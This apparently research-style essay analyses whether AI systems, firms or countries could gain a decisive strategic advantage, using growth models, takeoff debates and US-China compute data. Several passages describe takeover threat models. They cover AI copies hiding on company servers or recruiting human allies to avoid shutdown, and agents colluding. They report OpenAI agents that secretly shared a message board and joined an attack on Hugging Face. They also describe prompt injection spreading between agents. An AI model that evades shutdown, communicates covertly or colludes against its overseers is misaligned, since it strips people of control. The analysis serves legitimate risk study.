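How large a lead must be to be decisive depends on the opposition. As EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* points out, a technology that would have let its owner dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. Domination may also be much harder than destruction, because a ruler has to survive later attacks. If an AI system released a plague that killed most people, then lost its power supply because nobody was left to run it, it would have caused a catastrophe without a decisive strategic advantage.

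Between 1945 and 1949 only the United States had nuclear weapons. In the discussion under Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a later instalment of the notes on Bostrom's book, one participant suggested that the country could have dominated the world by bombing Soviet cities and quickly building more bombs. Another doubted it, because the Soviet Union had survived losing much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942 and might have responded by overrunning the rest of Europe. A third, drawing on Bostrom, said that a government would probably refuse an even gamble between dominating the world and being destroyed, but an AI system might accept it.

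One estimate in the same discussion was that a team with a budget of $1 billion would have to become about 10,000 times as productive to outcompete the rest of the world. The AI researcher Paul Christiano noted that even this would give the team only a modest fraction of world output. Multiplying the budget by 10,000 gives $10 trillion, about an eighth of what the world produced in 2014. A 1,000-fold increase would leave the team smaller than the world's militaries.

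Another participant objected that the team wouldn't need to outproduce everybody if it could defeat the most important armies or steal what others made. Christiano replied that AI looked better suited to production than to war, so a government would be more likely to seize a rich AI company's assets than the company would be to take everyone else's. He saw one realistic exception, in which a resource that had seemed minor, such as the capacity for AI research, suddenly became the most important one. A company with 0.01% of the world's resources could then have 90%.

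### Two growing rivals

A simple model shows when a modest lead becomes an overwhelming one. Let R stand for a rival's resources, for example its computing power adjusted for the quality of its methods. Suppose that

growth of R per year = g × R^p

Here g sets the general pace, and p describes the returns to size. If p is 1, all rivals grow by the same percentage. If p is above 1, larger rivals grow by a higher percentage, perhaps because they can use their AI systems to design better ones. If p is below 1, larger rivals grow by a lower percentage, perhaps because they have already made the easy improvements. Starting from R₀, the resources after t years are

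R = [R₀^(1−p) + (1 − p)gt]^(1/(1−p))

or R₀ × e^(gt) if p is exactly 1. The table shows what happens if the leader starts with 2 units, the follower starts with 1, and g is 0.5. All these numbers are invented.

| Years | Leader's multiple of follower, p = 0.5 | p = 1 | p = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.7 |
| 2 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 5.8 |
| 2.5 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 20.9 |

In the middle case the absolute gap grows from 1 unit to 3.5, but the leader still has only twice as much as the follower. The leader's relative advantage grows only in the last column, where its growth rate rises with its size. The formula gives the leader infinite resources after 2.8 years in that case, so in practice a constraint the formula leaves out, such as the time needed to build factories and power stations, would slow the growth before then.

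The follower can also copy. Suppose copying alone would shrink the gap, measured as the logarithm of the ratio between the rivals, at a rate of d per year. While the gap is small, the lead widens only if

(p − 1) × G > d

where G is the current growth rate. With p at 1.5 and G at 0.5, the follower can hold the gap steady by copying at a rate of 0.25, or about a quarter of the gap each year. If growth speeds up to 2, it has to copy four times as fast. Rapid growth therefore favours the leader when returns to size are high, unless ideas spread faster too.

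OpenAI's chips offer a rough comparison. If the company's capacity quadrupled every year while the world's tripled, as Epoch AI expected for 2026, OpenAI would go from about a ninth of the total to half in a little over five years. By then it would need about 1,400 times the computing power it used in 2025. Its growth has also depended on investors' money, so it isn't evidence that having more chips automatically leads to getting more.

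### Could one project pull away?

Bostrom compared how long it takes to get from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence with how far ahead the leading project is. If the transition takes a few days and the nearest rival is several months behind, the leader finishes before the rival starts. If it takes decades, the rival has time to invent, buy or steal the same methods. Bostrom thought that a transition lasting months or years could produce either outcome.

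Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, makes the case for a fast transition in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013). An AI system that improves its own design becomes better at finding the next improvement, so returns might stay high for a long time. Yudkowsky cites human evolution, noting that human brains are only a few times as large as those of chimpanzees and have a broadly similar structure, yet humans can do far more. Further gains in intelligence apparently did not become steadily harder to evolve.

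The economist Robin Hanson, who debated Yudkowsky in 2008, attributes much of that difference to culture, which lets people accumulate and share discoveries. On this view, large gains come from many small innovations spread across many trading parties. Farming and industry made the world economy grow much faster, but no single village or factory took over the world. A firm that makes a useful discovery usually sells it, loses employees who understand it, or sees competitors work it out. In terms of the model, the returns to size may be high for the world economy but not for any one participant.

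Yudkowsky's answer was that AI systems with different designs might not be able to share what they had learned. Twelve years of experience with large neural networks partly supports both sides. As Yudkowsky would have expected, companies can't usefully average the weights of unrelated models. But a model can learn from another model's answers, and published methods work for many different models. According to Epoch AI, the best models with public weights have trailed the best private ones by only four months on average since January 2026. So a good deal of knowledge spreads, though the companies' unreleased models may be further ahead.

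Grace asked why using intelligence to get more intelligence should cause explosive growth, when investing money to get more money usually doesn't. One participant answered that improving one's own mind is a new kind of investment, and that modern economic growth would have looked explosive to people in premodern societies. Grace also pointed out that until an AI system does most of the work of improving itself, most of the improvement comes from the rest of the world, which suggests that the rest of the world is also improving quickly.

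#### Whether a few months could be enough

Gradual progress doesn't rule out a decisive lead. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019), Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who later worked at OpenAI, argued that a lead of a few months amounts to a larger technological gap when progress is faster.

The effective computing power calculated earlier for OpenAI grows about 12-fold a year. At that pace, a rival seven months behind has about a quarter as much as the leader. If AI researchers made progress five times as fast and the rival stayed seven months behind, the leader would have about 1,400 times as much.

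Kokotajlo's argument depends mainly on whether the rival stays seven months behind. If the tools that accelerate research are on sale and both sides speed up on the same day, the leader still has only about four times as much as the rival, and the lag falls from seven months to about six weeks. The argument therefore works best if the leader keeps its research tools private, which is possible but means giving up some of the income that pays for its chips.

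Kokotajlo also draws on the Spanish conquests of the Aztec and Inca empires. Participants in Grace's discussion disputed this example too, because the Spaniards had help from smallpox and large numbers of local allies. Kokotajlo replied that an AI system would have allies as well, and that its takeover might look like a war between human factions in which it advised one side and ended up in charge. This reasonably answers the objection about allies, but it makes success depend on politics as well as technology. The system's advantage would also have to be large enough that its allies couldn't turn on it afterwards.

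#### Growing without a war

The research organisation Forethought has studied whether one country could outgrow all the others without attacking them. Countries that grow at the same constant rate keep their shares of the world economy. But if AI and robots make growth accelerate as an economy gets larger, the leading country can end up producing almost everything, as in the last column of the table. A country with most of the world's production could probably also build the strongest army.

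Other countries could respond while the leader was pulling ahead. Advanced chips depend on Dutch machines and Taiwanese factories, so the leader would need either continued Dutch and Taiwanese co-operation or a long time to replace the machines and factories. It could offer generous terms of trade, which would secure co-operation but also speed up growth elsewhere. A country with nuclear weapons could threaten to use them before it fell too far behind. An economic lead would therefore be decisive only if the leader could also withstand such threats.

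#### Services instead of an agent

Eric Drexler, an engineer who studies advanced technologies, questions whether there would be a single system. His *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) describes a future of many AI services, each of which does a limited job such as translating a document, designing a part or testing a new model. Together, these services could automate AI research, and could even reach superhuman ability in every field without any one of them having a long-term goal of its own.

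The main objection is that customers also want a system that can manage a long project, and connecting separate services with a planner produces something close to an agent. Some OpenAI agents that were supposed to work alone secretly shared a message board, which is also a warning that separation can fail. Drexler's supporters can reply that this happened because OpenAI left the agents a way to communicate, and that an operator can limit what each service remembers and which others it can contact.

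Even if Drexler is right about the technology, one company could own all the services. The people running it would then give the services the common purpose they lacked. Drexler's argument is a reason to doubt that a single AI agent would gain a decisive strategic advantage, but a much weaker reason to doubt that a company or government would.

### Many copies and no leader

In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, published on Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky supposes that somebody creates an AI system that can do any job a person could do remotely. He does not assume that one system has to be far more intelligent than the rest. Training such a system would take far more computing power than running it, so its creator could use the same chips to run several hundred million copies for a year. That is more than 1,000 times the staff of Google, more than 100 times the personnel of the American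 armed forces, and 5% to 10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money, rent more chips and find ways of running more copies on each.

Whether enough hardware exists depends on how much each copy has to remember. If each H100 can hold about 30 short conversations, the chips in operation at the end of 2025 could have held very roughly 480 million at once. But a Rubin chip has room for little more than two agents with contexts of a million tokens, so 300 million such agents would need about 130 million of these chips, even if the models' weights took up no memory. Karnofsky's population looks plausible for simple jobs, but not yet for jobs that require months of independent planning.

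Cold Takes argues that AI systems might keep people from switching off their servers by recruiting human allies to buy property and run servers for them, or by hiding on a company's machines while appearing to do their normal work. They could then use this "headquarters" to make money and develop weapons until attacking it would bring unacceptable losses. METR's findings from early 2026 give only limited support to the idea of hiding on a company's machines, because METR doubted that agents could make a rogue deployment very robust.

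A second objection is that many companies and governments will have AI, so their systems will keep each other in check. Karnofsky argues that this doesn't help if the AI systems share goals that people don't and are willing to work together. The relevant comparison would then be between the resources of all the AI systems and those of all people, and no single system would need to dominate the others.

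This reply is valid, but it depends entirely on co-ordination. Cold Takes openly assumes co-ordination and leaves why AI systems would rebel to other essays. If the systems had divided loyalties, the rest would resist a rebellion by some of them, and the balance of power would matter again. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, which begins a series on how AI could give one actor world domination, proposes assessing each route separately. This seems sensible, because a route through weapons research needs different resources from one that relies on millions of hidden agents.

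### Would linked systems act as one?

Bostrom and Sotala both listed shared goals among the advantages of digital minds. Copies of a model have the same weights, but that doesn't guarantee they have the same goals. If a buyer and a seller both use the same model to negotiate over a house, one copy has instructions to lower the price and the other to raise it, so they work against each other. To act as one, the copies would need an aim that didn't depend on whom each was working for.

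On OpenAI's message board, some agents put the group ahead of their own tasks, which is the best evidence so far that copies can develop such an aim. But about 500 of the 1,200 agents took no part in the attack on Hugging Face.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) divides the failures of interacting AI systems into three kinds. In *miscoordination*, systems want the same thing but fail to achieve it together. In *conflict*, they want different things. In *collusion*, they co-operate when people need them not to. For a linked system to seize power from people, the AIs in it would have to collude successfully on a huge scale. Miscoordination and conflict would tend to break up that collusion, but they might also do a lot of damage, so disunity among AI systems wouldn't necessarily keep people safe.

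#### Bargains between different systems

Systems with different owners or goals can still gain from joining, but they have to trust each other. Suppose two companies' systems could produce 60 and 40 units of value separately, or 130 together. If they split the extra 30 equally, they get 75 and 55. But if the larger company could learn the smaller one's methods during the partnership and then produce 110 units alone, it would do better to leave. The smaller company can foresee this, so it will hold back its best methods or refuse to join.

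Hammond and colleagues list such *commitment problems* among the factors that make multi-agent failures more likely. Contracts and courts reduce these problems for companies. AI systems acting against their owners' wishes could not rely on courts, but they might find substitutes, such as inspecting each other's code.

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo and four colleagues published in 2025, describes one way rival systems might unite. In one of its two endings, the leading American AI system and its Chinese rival negotiate in secret and jointly design a successor, Consensus-1, to pursue a compromise between their goals. The two governments believe it will enforce a peace treaty. Consensus-1 then replaces both systems and eventually kills almost everyone. This is a story, not evidence that such a merger would work. But linking two rivals wouldn't be enough to unite them, and in the scenario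 they build a third system that both can trust.

The patchwork of specialised agents that Tomašev and colleagues describe is a looser union. Such a network might be able to do almost anything that someone requested and paid for, without having goals of its own. But it could drift towards results that none of its members chose, much as traders can cause a market crash that all of them want to avoid. Tomašev and colleagues therefore want agents to deal with each other in controlled markets, with records of their actions, reputations they can lose, and human oversight.

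#### What spreads through the links

Connections between agents also let mistakes and attacks spread. An agent can mistake text in another agent's message for instructions, so somebody who takes control of one agent may be able to take control of the others. If each compromised agent compromised one more in every round of messages, the number would double each round, and an attacker could go from one agent to more than a million in 20 rounds.

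Larger groups also give an attack more places to start. If each agent independently has a 0.1% chance of being compromised, a group of 1,000 has a 63% chance of containing at least one compromised agent. The operator can require agents to check messages and can limit which agents may contact each other. These measures slow attacks, but they also slow useful work, so a secure group benefits less from being linked.

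Copies of one model also share weaknesses, so an attack that works on one will probably work on all of them. An error in a shared update can reach every copy. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate, that had little in common except the software. A group that uses several different models is harder to disable with a single fault, but its members are less likely to share a goal.

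A similar trade-off applies to how the group is organised. A lead agent can keep thousands of others working on one plan, but if it fails or an opponent captures it, the whole group may stop working or begin working for the opponent. The group could instead keep several possible leaders and have them vote, but voting would take time and the leaders might disagree. A system that depended on a few data centres would also have physical weak points, including power lines, cooling plants and cables, which an opponent could attack without any AI of its own.

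### A real gap in computing power

The United States and China offer a rare opportunity to see how much a large lead in computing power increases AI capability. *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) examines one of China's largest AI data centres, which Huawei runs in Inner Mongolia. Cottier and Bye counted the cooling units visible in satellite images and estimated how much heat the units could remove, which indicates how much power the computers inside can use. From this and Huawei's chip sales, they estimated that about 113,000 Huawei chips were operating there.

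Each of the newer chips does about three-quarters of the work of an H100, so Horinger has about 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000. That is about 7% of the computing power of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, or between 3% and 12% if the only uncertainty is in the estimate for Horinger. Two other Chinese sites probably match or slightly exceed Horinger. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that Horinger will reach 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028, about an eighth of what Colossus 2 has now.

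The gap between the two countries' models is much smaller. Every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, according to Epoch AI, but the best Chinese models have trailed by only seven months on average, with a range of four to 14 months.

#### Why the lag is so short

Comparing the largest sites exaggerates the difference between America and China. In Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, Dan Wang of the Hoover Institution estimates that America has roughly seven times China's total computing capacity and that its models are six to nine months ahead.

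These two figures fit together surprisingly well. If effective computing power grows 12-fold a year, the time needed to grow sevenfold is

ln 7 / ln 12 ≈ 0.78 years

or about nine months. The 14-fold gap between the largest sites would correspond to about 13 months. A developer with a seventh of the computing power and equally good methods should therefore be about nine months behind. The agreement may be partly luck, because the 12-fold figure describes one American company and nobody knows exactly what share of its computing power each country uses for training.

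China may also have more computing power than official figures suggest. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimate that Huawei will produce about 1/25 as much computing power as Nvidia. But Chinese developers don't rely only on Huawei. Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell* looked in the public weights of Chinese models for traces of the random numbers they started from, which differ slightly depending on the chip that produced them. The traces in six models that four Chinese companies have released since April 2026 matched Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the United States bans companies from exporting to China. This is fairly direct evidence of which chips created the starting weights, and it makes it likely, though not certain, that the same kind of chip trained the models.

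Chinese developers have also learned from American models. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded in a joint report that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. The committee was arguing for tougher measures against China, so it had a reason to emphasize copying over China's own research. But distillation does work, and it requires access to the answers of a rival's model rather than to the rival's chips. In the two-rival model, distillation raises d, the rate at which the follower closes the gap.

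CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* adds that a country needs a critical mass of chips but doesn't need as many as its rival. In its assessment, China had access to enough chips to match leading American training runs, which then used around 100,000. But China would have to keep expanding its supply, because a single frontier model might need millions of chips by 2030. A follower can therefore stay close for years and then drop out when the minimum becomes too expensive.

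#### What a lag in months leaves out

The size of the gap also depends on what one measures. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-owned newspaper China Daily, put the difference in performance at around 3%, the lowest on record. The gap was much larger in tests of hacking ability. The British and American governments' AI institutes tested Kimi K3, a leading Chinese model, in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). It scored 32.2% overall, compared with an average of 76.2% for the top American models, according to Shen's *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026).

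A country trying to disable an opponent's weapons would care more about a model's hacking ability than its average performance, so a small lag on a general index could hide a large military advantage. But scoring 76% on a test doesn't amount to a decisive strategic advantage. Nuclear submarines and people with radios keep working even if an opponent has better hackers, and a defender can use its own models to find and repair weaknesses.

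If two countries had equally good models, the one with more chips would still have more power because it could run more copies. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) argued mainly that total computing power would matter more for the economy. It also predicted that China would probably match American models that year, which didn't happen, but its main argument doesn't depend on that forecast. With seven times the capacity, the United States could run about seven times as many copies of an equally good model. On Karnofsky's reasoning, that would be a substantial advantage, although the benefit grows more slowly than the number of copies when they all work on the same question.

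The gap may soon widen. According to The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips*, the American government and American AI companies began restricting the methods Chinese developers relied on in November 2026. Anthropic, which competes with the Chinese companies and so has an interest in such restrictions, argues that controls on chips and copying could give democracies a commanding lead by 2028, and that without further action China could stay close to the frontier. If Chinese models fall further behind after the restrictions take effect, access to American chips and models was probably what kept the lag so short. If they don't, a large lead in computing power matters even less than the seven-month figure suggests.
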